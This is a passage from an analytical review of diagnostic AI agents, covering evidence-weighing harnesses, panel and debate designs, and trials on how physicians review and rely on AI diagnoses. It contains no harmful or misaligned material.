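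Some systems weigh the evidence explicitly. *GraphDx* (2026) gives a model a medical knowledge graph, which links diseases to their findings, and a program that scores the evidence and plans the next test. Llama-3.3 succeeded in 65.7% of cases by itself and in 77.5% with the graph. Adding the program raised the success rate to 88.3% and cut the rate of harmful results from 11.2% to 4.3%. When the program used a graph the model had made up, the success rate was only 71.5%. We can't credit the whole gain to better weighing, because the program also chose better tests.

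Chen and colleagues' agent modestly reduced errors on look-alike cases. It marks each finding as present, absent or unmentioned, whereas the table doctors fill in during deliberate reflection doesn't separate absent findings from unmentioned ones.

### How EVD-Harness works

In September 2026, Feng and colleagues published their benchmark along with EVD-Harness, software that controls when a model may submit a diagnosis, without changing the model. It combines two of the clinical methods: looking up distinguishing findings and taking a second look.

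Before the agent sees any patients, a language model builds a reference wiki from published case reports. For each report, it extracts the final diagnosis, the competing diagnoses, the features they share and the findings that the report's authors used to tell them apart. Feng and colleagues excluded reports linked to the test cases. The software then goes through these steps for each new observation:

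1. It adds the observation to a complete record of the patient's evidence.
2. It retrieves wiki pages about the candidate diagnoses and asks the model which of them the evidence now separates.
3. The model proposes one of the ten candidates or waits. It sees all the evidence, but only the last two actions.
4. If the model proposes a diagnosis, a "witness" reviews it. The witness is the same model in a separate conversation. It must explain which findings favour the diagnosis over its competitors, identify any missing information that could change the choice, and quote the patient's record.
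5. The software checks that each quotation appears word for word in the record. The model gets one chance to correct faulty quotations.
6. The software submits the diagnosis or waits for the next observation.

The submission rule is

submission turn = min { t : Sₜ = 1 and ∅ ≠ Qₜ ⊆ Pₜ }

Sₜ is 1 if the witness accepts the diagnosis at observation t, explains the distinguishing evidence and finds no important gap. Qₜ is the set of quotations, and Pₜ is the set of all passages in the record so far. Qₜ must contain at least one quotation, and every quotation must be genuine.

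In the case of the man with hearing loss, surgeons found a clay-like substance behind his eardrum. If the model proposes "fungus ball" at that point, the witness should object that nobody has examined the tissue, and the agent waits. Two observations later, the witness can quote the laboratory's description of branching fungal threads, and the diagnosis is accepted.

The history records a rejected diagnosis only as "wait", so it doesn't show the model its earlier guess. This should make it harder to anchor on that guess, though Feng and colleagues didn't test this feature separately. The citation check can catch an invented finding, but not a genuine quotation that fails to support the diagnosis. The dermatology system CORA showed how easily relevant-looking passages can mislead physicians, and here the only safeguard against them is the witness's judgement.

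### Better answers or more answers?

The table gives percentages without and with EVD-Harness. I calculated the last column from the others.

| Model | Correct, all cases | Submitted early | Never answered | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60.9 → 75.6 | 50.2 → 14.9 | 2.7 → 2.4 | 63 → 77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.9 → 68.4 | 22.3 → 17.8 | 39.3 → 1.3 | 71 → 69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9 → 62.9 | 36.0 → 14.4 | 16.4 → 6.0 | 61 → 67 |
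| Kimi-K2.6 | 60.2 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 20.4 | 5.3 → 2.9 | 64 → 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.2 → 85.3 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 59.8 → 8.4 | 85 → 93 |

Claude Opus 4.8 gained 51 points, mostly by answering more often. If it had answered 91.6% of cases at its old accuracy of 85%, it would have scored about 78%. The remaining 7 points or so came from better answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's entire gain came from answering more often, since its answers became slightly less accurate.

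The results for Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.6 are better evidence that the method reduces premature closure. Both models were already answering nearly every case, so their gains of 15 and 18 points came from better answers. Their early submissions also fell by more than half.

The harness also made the agents much more stable. Reordering the evidence changed 28.5–44.5% of outcomes without it and 0.9–4.5% with it. When a strong misleading finding pointed to a wrong diagnosis, the agents submitted that diagnosis in 27.4–66.4% of cases without the harness and 6.0–15.5% with it, before corrective evidence arrived. Much of the original order effect came from agents stopping at different points, so the improvement may come more from consistent stopping than from better weighing of the evidence.

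### Separating knowledge from checking

Feng and colleagues tested the agents on a sample of 200 cases with the wiki, the witness or both removed. The figures are the percentages of cases the agents got right.

| Model | Original set-up | Harness without either | Witness only | Wiki only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59.5 | 57.5 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 75.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
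| Qwen3-32B | 54.0 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.5 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 86.5 |

For the four open-weight models, the wiki alone added 12 to 22 points and the witness alone added 4 to 11. For Claude Opus 4.8, three-quarters of the gain came from the shorter action history and new response format, before it had the wiki or the witness. The wiki and the witness then added only 2.5 points each when used alone, but 11.5 when used together.

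The wiki also did more than the witness to prevent early submissions. The open-weight models submitted early in 19.5–27.0% of cases with the wiki alone, compared with 39.5–63.0% with the witness alone. This makes sense, because a reviewer who doesn't know which finding separates two diseases can't easily tell that it's missing.

Another experiment tested whether the wiki's content and organisation mattered. Random pages raised accuracy by exactly one point in all five models, while pages that matched the patient's findings and the candidates raised it by 3 to 5 points. Presenting the same pages as contrasts, with shared and distinguishing findings for each pair of candidates, added another 4 to 6 points. These contrasts closely resemble the exercise in which Brazilian residents marked the findings that separate look-alike diseases, so the gain is good evidence that the method also works on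 agents. The results are oddly uniform for such different models, so I would like to see someone else repeat the experiment.

Random pages cut Qwen3.8-27B's early wrong answers from 26.0% of cases to 12.5%, but overall accuracy barely changed. Reference text may therefore make some models wait longer before answering, even when it is irrelevant. Waiting didn't improve accuracy much unless the text also helped the model choose a diagnosis.

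The witness can also make answers less accurate. Feng and colleagues tested the harness on DiagnosisArena, a set of multiple-choice questions that supply all the evidence at once. The wiki without the witness was the best version for every model, and adding the witness lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 7.8 points. Waiting could not bring more evidence, and any answer the witness did not approve counted as wrong. A checking step like this is therefore most useful when waiting can bring the agent more evidence. More computation alone does not explain the wiki's benefit, because taking the most common of six direct answers gained less than 4 points.

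The witness might work better if it diagnosed the case before seeing the proposal. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that models acting as judges lose independence when they see earlier scores, even scores assigned at random. That study isn't medical, but the witness is in a similar position, as is a clinician who sees the agent's diagnosis first.

A bigger limitation is the fixed list of ten candidates, which always includes the right diagnosis. The software uses the list to choose which wiki pages to retrieve, and the witness uses it as a source of nine alternatives to rule out. The Berlin students' checklist helped only when it included the right diagnosis. An agent on a ward would have to write its own list, so EVD-Harness will probably help less there. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended diagnosis and active questioning remain to be studied.

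### An agent with a built-in challenger

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) chooses its own questions and tests instead of following a fixed list. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that distinguish between those diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist checks the panel's work for consistency.

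The panel worked on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short summary, and a separate model with access to the full case revealed further findings only when the panel asked for them. If the panel ordered a test that wasn't in the published case, that model invented a plausible result. For the main results, the panel ran on OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that is now old.

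| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians (56 newest cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), emphasises that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. But these physicians were generalists working without search engines on cases they would often have referred to a specialist. The comparison with o3 alone is more useful for judging MAI-DxO's panel. Without a budget limit, the panel cut costs by 40%, but its 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models was 11 points.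 This suggests that the strongest current models might gain little accuracy from the panel, though it could still save money.

Nori and colleagues did not test Dr. Challenger's contribution separately. Their variants changed what the panel could ask or spend and how many panels took part, but none removed only this role. After reading cases where the panel and o3 disagreed, they credited the panel's willingness to change course to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger together. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone pursued antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795. But Dr. Hypothesis had raised the possibility of a toxin, so this isn't evidence that arguing against the leading diagnosis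 helped.

A published transcript has the same problem. The panel first favoured IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, in a woman with thickened tissue around her kidneys and aorta. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood disorder. After a blood test for IgG4 came back normal, the panel moved Erdheim-Chester to the top of its list. The test result might have caused the switch even without Dr. Challenger's comment.

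A challenger could also do harm. GPT-4o nearly always gave up a correct diagnosis when Lopez and colleagues' simulated clinician argued against it. An agent that can't tell good objections from bad ones may also abandon correct diagnoses when it argues with itself.

### Debate between agents

The use of several agents to correct each other predates MAI-DxO. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations* (2024) used conversations between agents to reduce cognitive bias, and *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) added a dissenting "Catfish" agent to disrupt easy agreement. Later papers include *Dialectic-Med* (2026), which uses adversarial debate, and *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026).

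One successor, *Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026), did test debate separately. Its system, DxChain, has three stages. It first summarises the patient's acute problems, chronic conditions and risk factors. It then plans the investigation, predicting each result and replanning if the result conflicts with the prediction. Finally, an "angel" argues for each doubtful diagnosis, a "devil" argues against it, and a judge keeps, changes or discards it. Lv and colleagues added the stages one at a time, using GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 heart patients' records.

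| Stages in use | Main diagnosis correct | Match with the full list of diagnoses (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1% | 32.0 |
| Summary | 75.4% | 39.0 |
| Summary and planning | 86.7% | 44.5 |
| Summary, planning and debate | 86.3% | 47.5 |

The debate improved the full list of diagnoses but not the main one. Patients in this collection had 14 diagnoses on average, so the debate may help by removing doubtful secondary ones. The planning stage helped far more. It includes stating an expected result in advance, which resembles the step in deliberate reflection where a doctor lists findings that should be present, and seems a promising guard against anchoring. But this stage also added searches and specialist agents, so we don't know how much the stated expectations contributed.

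Outside medicine, *LLM-as-an-Investigator* found a clearer benefit from criticism. Removing the step that generates arguments against the current hypothesis lowered the system's score from 79.2 to 74.0. In *HeartAgent* (2026), a cardiology system, removing the specialist reviewer lowered top-three diagnostic accuracy by an average of 4.9%. Removing the curated knowledge base lowered it by 9.5%, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding that knowledge helps more than checking.

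### Which methods carry over?

Looking up the findings that separate similar diseases is the best-supported method, because Feng and colleagues varied only the knowledge in the harness. A separate check also helps agents, but its benefit is smaller and depends on whether the agent can wait for more evidence. General warnings about bias are as disappointing in agents as in clinicians.

No one has yet convincingly tested required differentials or built-in challengers in agents that choose their own diagnostic tests. Researchers could run MAI-DxO with Dr. Hypothesis's list, with Dr. Challenger, with both and with neither, replacing any removed instructions with neutral text of the same length. They should count correct diagnoses that become wrong as well as wrong ones that are corrected. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost at about $0.15 per case, so running all 304 cases in four versions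 would cost roughly $180.

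## Which ways of working protect the reviewer?

A hospital that uses a diagnostic agent decides what its reviewers see, in what order, and what they must do before approving a diagnosis. These choices matter because training alone doesn't seem to be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial with planted errors had all taken a course on language models.

### Who should answer first?

A reviewer who diagnoses the case before seeing the agent's answer can compare the two. Disagreement is a reason to look again, while agreement means that two separate readings of the findings support the same diagnosis. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may never form a separate view. But a reviewer who answers first may anchor on their own diagnosis. For example, a doctor who has already written "heart failure" may dismiss an agent that correctly suggests an embolism.

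*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 70 US physicians, nearly all internists, who used a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. The AI-first group pasted in a vignette and saw the model's five most likely diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The AI-second group answered without the model, using ordinary references such as PubMed, then pasted in the vignette and their answers. The model gave its own analysis and a table that compared and criticised both sets of diagnoses, and the physicians kept or revised their answers. The AI-first group could also ask for this comparison.

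Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possibility, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI-second physicians, before seeing the AI | 75% | |
| AI-second physicians, final answers | 82% | 11 min 28 s |
| AI-first physicians | 85% | 10 min 31 s |
| AI alone | 87% | |

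Both groups did better than physicians without AI, and their overall scores did not differ significantly (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points, with positive values favouring AI-first). Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient.

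This is weak evidence for showing the AI's answer first in general. The model was more accurate than the physicians, so those who relied more on it would tend to score higher. The researchers planted no errors, and the scores don't show which order protects a reviewer when the AI is wrong. Part of the AI-second group's 7-point gain may also have come from reconsidering their answers. The Swiss physicians in *Think Twice* gained 4 to 5 points by reconsidering cases without AI, although their cases and scoring were different.

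The argument for answering before seeing the AI's suggestion is stronger when the AI makes mistakes. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin conditions to 153 primary care physicians, who could give up to three diagnoses for each. The AI was right on about 79% of the images. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to answer before seeing its suggestion and others to see it first. Both groups answered twice, so that neither had more chances to think, and the AI-first group gave its second answer with the suggestion hidden. When the AI was wrong, the physicians who had seen its suggestion first did worse. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

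Physicians' overall accuracy held steady in this experiment when the AI was wrong, but they had few correct diagnoses to lose, since without AI they ranked the right diagnosis first for only 11.5% of the images. A more accurate reviewer would have more correct diagnoses to lose from seeing the agent's answer first.

### The cost of answering first

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) show that reviewers who answer first can miss diagnoses that the AI gets right. The trial tested 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them nephrologists, on difficult kidney cases. Clinicians in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. Their final lists included the right diagnosis in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without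 AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

When a clinician was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the clinician corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases. In the other 93, the clinician did not adopt the right diagnosis, even though it was on the screen. Only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, and 85 corrections for one lost diagnosis is an excellent ratio. But the 1.5% loss rate probably understates how often clinicians give in when the AI contradicts them, because the 69 seem to include every answer that was right at first, even those GPT-5 agreed with.

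The AI group's first answers were right in 25.4% of cases, well below the 37.2% for clinicians who knew they would get no help. The groups may have differed by chance, or people may put less effort into a first answer when they know the AI's suggestion is coming. If so, requiring an independent answer would protect reviewers less than it appears to, because a careless first answer is less likely to help them catch the agent's mistakes.

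A broader comparison also supports having reviewers form their own view. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one side handed the case to the other, as happens when a doctor only approves finished diagnoses.

### Keeping the agent independent

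In their AI-second workflow, Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case by itself before considering the physician's answers, but the same message contained those answers. After noticing this problem, they took 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette, and compared the model's "independent" analysis with what physicians in the AI-second group had written.

| | Model had not seen the physician's answers | Model had seen them |
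|---|---|---|
| All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in its analysis | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps appeared in its analysis | 24% | 52% |

The sample covered only two vignettes, and GPT-4o judged which answers matched. But the difference in diagnoses, 1 case against 14, is hard to attribute to chance. The model anchored on the physician despite explicit instructions not to.

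A second opinion loses some of its main benefit when the agent has already read the reviewer's answer. In an invented example, a reviewer puts the probability of heart failure at 60% and of embolism at 40%. An independent agent answers "heart failure" for 80% of patients who have it and 30% of those with an embolism, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and raises the probability of heart failure to 80%. An agent that has read the reviewer's answer says "heart failure" for 90% and 75% of these patients. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so the probability should rise only to 64%. The reviewer sees the same answer in both cases and may feel equally reassured. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 96–97% of physicians said the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their differential diagnosis.

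The software should run the agent on the case before giving it the reviewer's answer, then compare the two answers in a separate step. This is easy, takes none of the reviewer's time, and prevents the agent from copying the reviewer's answer. Telling the agent to ignore an answer it has already read evidently doesn't work well.

### One diagnosis or several?

Older evidence also supports giving suggestions early. In a randomised trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues (2015), 297 general practitioners diagnosed simulated patients and could ask for further information. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before gathering this information. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw which alternatives they had not yet ruled out. The early list raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points compared with no support, while the late list made no significant difference. Spitzer and colleagues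 cite research on this question when they suggest that a language model's explanations may work best early in the diagnostic process.

This seems to conflict with the finding that physicians do worse when they see a wrong AI answer first. The likely explanation is that the two kinds of suggestion affect different decisions. Doctors can use a list of possibilities at the start of a consultation to decide what to ask about, whereas an agent's diagnosis at the end of its workup influences what the reviewer concludes, at a point when the reviewer may have no chance to ask anything.

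A list can also narrow a reviewer's thinking if it comes with the agent's conclusion. This may be why radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong first choice as their diagnosis more often when it headed a ranked list than when it appeared alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. They cite earlier research on fault trees, which are diagrams that break a problem into its possible causes. In that research, people became less sensitive to missing branches as the number of listed branches grew.

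The experiment did not test that explanation, and the list was also longer, at about 209 words compared with 63 for the single diagnosis. A useful trial would give every reviewer the same diagnoses but vary when they appear and whether the agent has ranked them. Showing reviewers an unranked list before the findings, and the agent's choice only after they have made their own, might keep the benefit of the reminder without anchoring them.

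### Making the reviewer think

Designers have long looked for ways to stop people from accepting a computer's advice too easily. Everett and colleagues cite two systems from 1983 that criticised a physician's own plan instead of offering a separate one. *To trust or to think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions" outside medicine. These interface features interrupt quick acceptance, for example by making people decide before they see the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. They reduced overreliance more than showing explanations did, but people rated the designs that reduced it most the lowest. That is a practical problem for a hospital if its staff can find ways around a screen they dislike.

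*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested a gentler intervention. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. The nudge group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests. Beside each recommendation, they saw a percentage and a traffic light based on confidence ratings from three language models made by different companies.

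 The nudge group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration, the light was meant to turn red if the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and give a red light. Reserving green for complete confidence is sensible, because reviewers may relax when they see a green light.

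The gain is encouraging, but it probably overstates how well the light would work on an agent's own mistakes. People planted the errors in this trial, and other models may detect planted errors fairly easily. Other models are more likely to miss an agent's natural mistakes, as the close agreement between the triage models suggests. The registration also listed GPT-5.1 as one of the three raters, so the model that wrote the advice would help to rate it. The physicians got both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the light or the accuracy figure helped them.

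The average gain also doesn't show what happens when the light is wrong. An orange or green light on a wrong diagnosis could make a reviewer less careful than no light at all, and a red light on a right one could make the reviewer reject it. Suppose reviewers without a light catch half of an agent's errors. With one, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the rest. If the light marks a share *s* of the errors red, then

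share of errors caught = 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s)

This is above one half only when *s* is above one half. With these invented figures, a light that flags 80% of errors raises the share caught to 68%, and one that flags 40% lowers it to 44%.

False alarms matter more in practice than in the trial, where half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones. At the trial's error rate, 89% of the red lights would be justified, but the share falls to 47% if only one in ten diagnoses is wrong. Reviewers who find that most red lights are false may start to ignore them.

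### Reviewing during a consultation

These language-model trials all used finished cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system that works while the doctor is still asking questions. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In 140 of the consultations, a copilot built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the copilot.

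The copilot also ran in the background during the other 120 consultations, so Cusacovich and colleagues could count how often physicians made the same wrong diagnosis as the copilot without seeing its answer. The trials with planted errors lacked this comparison.

| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among up to three (adjusted) | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| First diagnosis matched a right suggestion | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
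| First diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Average consultation | 5 min 29 s | 6 min 4 s |

Physicians followed a visible wrong suggestion more than half the time, but many of those who did would probably have made the same mistake without it. The adjusted difference was 17 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero (−2.7 to 36.8), so the evidence of overreliance is suggestive but not conclusive.

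The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how many right diagnoses were lost. Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 61 of the 120 unassisted consultations and 79 of the 140 assisted ones. If the physician's and copilot's diagnoses were always counted as a match when both were right, physicians were right in 14 of 47 cases (30%) when a wrong suggestion was hidden and in 6 of 51 (12%) when it was visible. By this estimate, the copilot added about 11 right first diagnoses per 100 consultations and lost about 7, so the losses offset more than half of the gains.

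The copilot helped physicians most on the hardest cases, but on the easiest quarter they did 7.7 points worse with it. Cusacovich and colleagues classed cases by how well physicians did on them without AI, so cases that went well by luck would count as easy and would tend to look worse with the copilot even if it did no harm. Even so, it would make sense for a copilot to offer no advice on cases that physicians handle well alone.

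Google tested a more formal kind of review in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Its AMIE system interviewed simulated patients by text but could not give them individual medical advice. It wrote a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, which a primary care physician could edit before approving. The researchers report that histories and final decisions were better with AMIE than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other physicians did the interviews under the same restriction. These clinicians were not used to working this way, so the comparison probably understates their ability. The study also compared whole teams, so the better decisions could have come from better interviews even if the reviewers caught few errors.

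### Findings nobody gathered

Reviewers who answer first make a diagnosis before seeing the agent's, but if the agent stopped gathering evidence early, even an independent diagnosis rests on the same incomplete evidence. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their vignettes assumed the questioning, examination and choice of tests had already been done. The same limitation applies to the kidney cases and to the vignettes in the nudge trial.

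In the embolism example, suppose a summary reads "no leg swelling noted". The reviewer can't tell whether someone examined the legs and found them normal or nobody looked. If someone did examine them, the normal finding has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and lowers the probability of embolism from 10% to about 6%. If nobody looked, the probability is still 10%, and an examination that found a swollen calf would raise it to 40%.

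Access to the original record helps reviewers catch some errors. One physician in Everett and colleagues' trial noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. A reviewer given only the word "fever" could not have caught this, but the physician also had the vignette to check. The full record doesn't help when it lacks the necessary information because nobody asked the question or ordered the test.

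A live copilot has the same limitation, because it receives only the answers to questions the doctor asks. This may be one reason physicians so often reached the copilot's wrong diagnosis without having seen it. The copilot's suggested questions could bring out some of the missing information, as could a reviewer who meets the patient. The specialists who used the PreA chatbot took their own histories, so they could find information its report had left out.

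For reviewers who work only from a file, the software could list the findings that would distinguish the agent's diagnosis from each dangerous alternative, and mark each finding as present, absent or never checked. It could also require the reviewer to name the missing finding most likely to change the diagnosis before approving it. This step comes from deliberate reflection and should take much less time than the full procedure. It would help only if the reviewer could then order the test or send the agent back to ask about it. Researchers could evaluate this approach by removing a decisive finding from some files and measuring how often reviewers request it.

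### What the protection costs

The trials measured different things, but they give some idea of what each way of working gains and loses.

| Way of working | Gain | Loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, then GPT-5 (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 85 wrong answers corrected | 93 correct suggestions not adopted, 1 right answer lost | No significant difference from working without AI |
| Own answer, then GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues) | Score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases | Score fell in 12 cases | About 1 minute longer than AI-first |
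| Live copilot (Cusacovich and colleagues) | About 11 right first diagnoses per 100 consultations | About 7 per 100 | 35 seconds longer than without AI |

A traffic-light signal should take only seconds to read, but how much time it saves or adds depends mainly on how reviewers respond to a red light. Convincing citations are also quick to read, but they seem to make reviewers accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

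Whether an independent first answer is worth the time depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong. Among physicians who followed Everett and colleagues' instructions, the AI-second workflow took 92 seconds longer per case, or about two and a half hours per 100 cases. If it halved the number of inherited errors, preventing one would take 73 minutes of extra work at the rate in the skin-lesion experiment (about 4.2 per 100 readings) and more than 20 hours at the rate in the lung-slide experiment (about 0.2 per 100).

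The added time could be even greater in practice. Everett and colleagues' AI-first physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case, so answering alone first added relatively little. The specialists in the PreA trial spent about 15 seconds reading each report. If reviewers that fast had to answer alone first, they would lose most of the time the agent saved. A hospital could require an independent answer only in cases where a missed diagnosis would be dangerous, and in a random sample of the rest to measure how often the agent is wrong.
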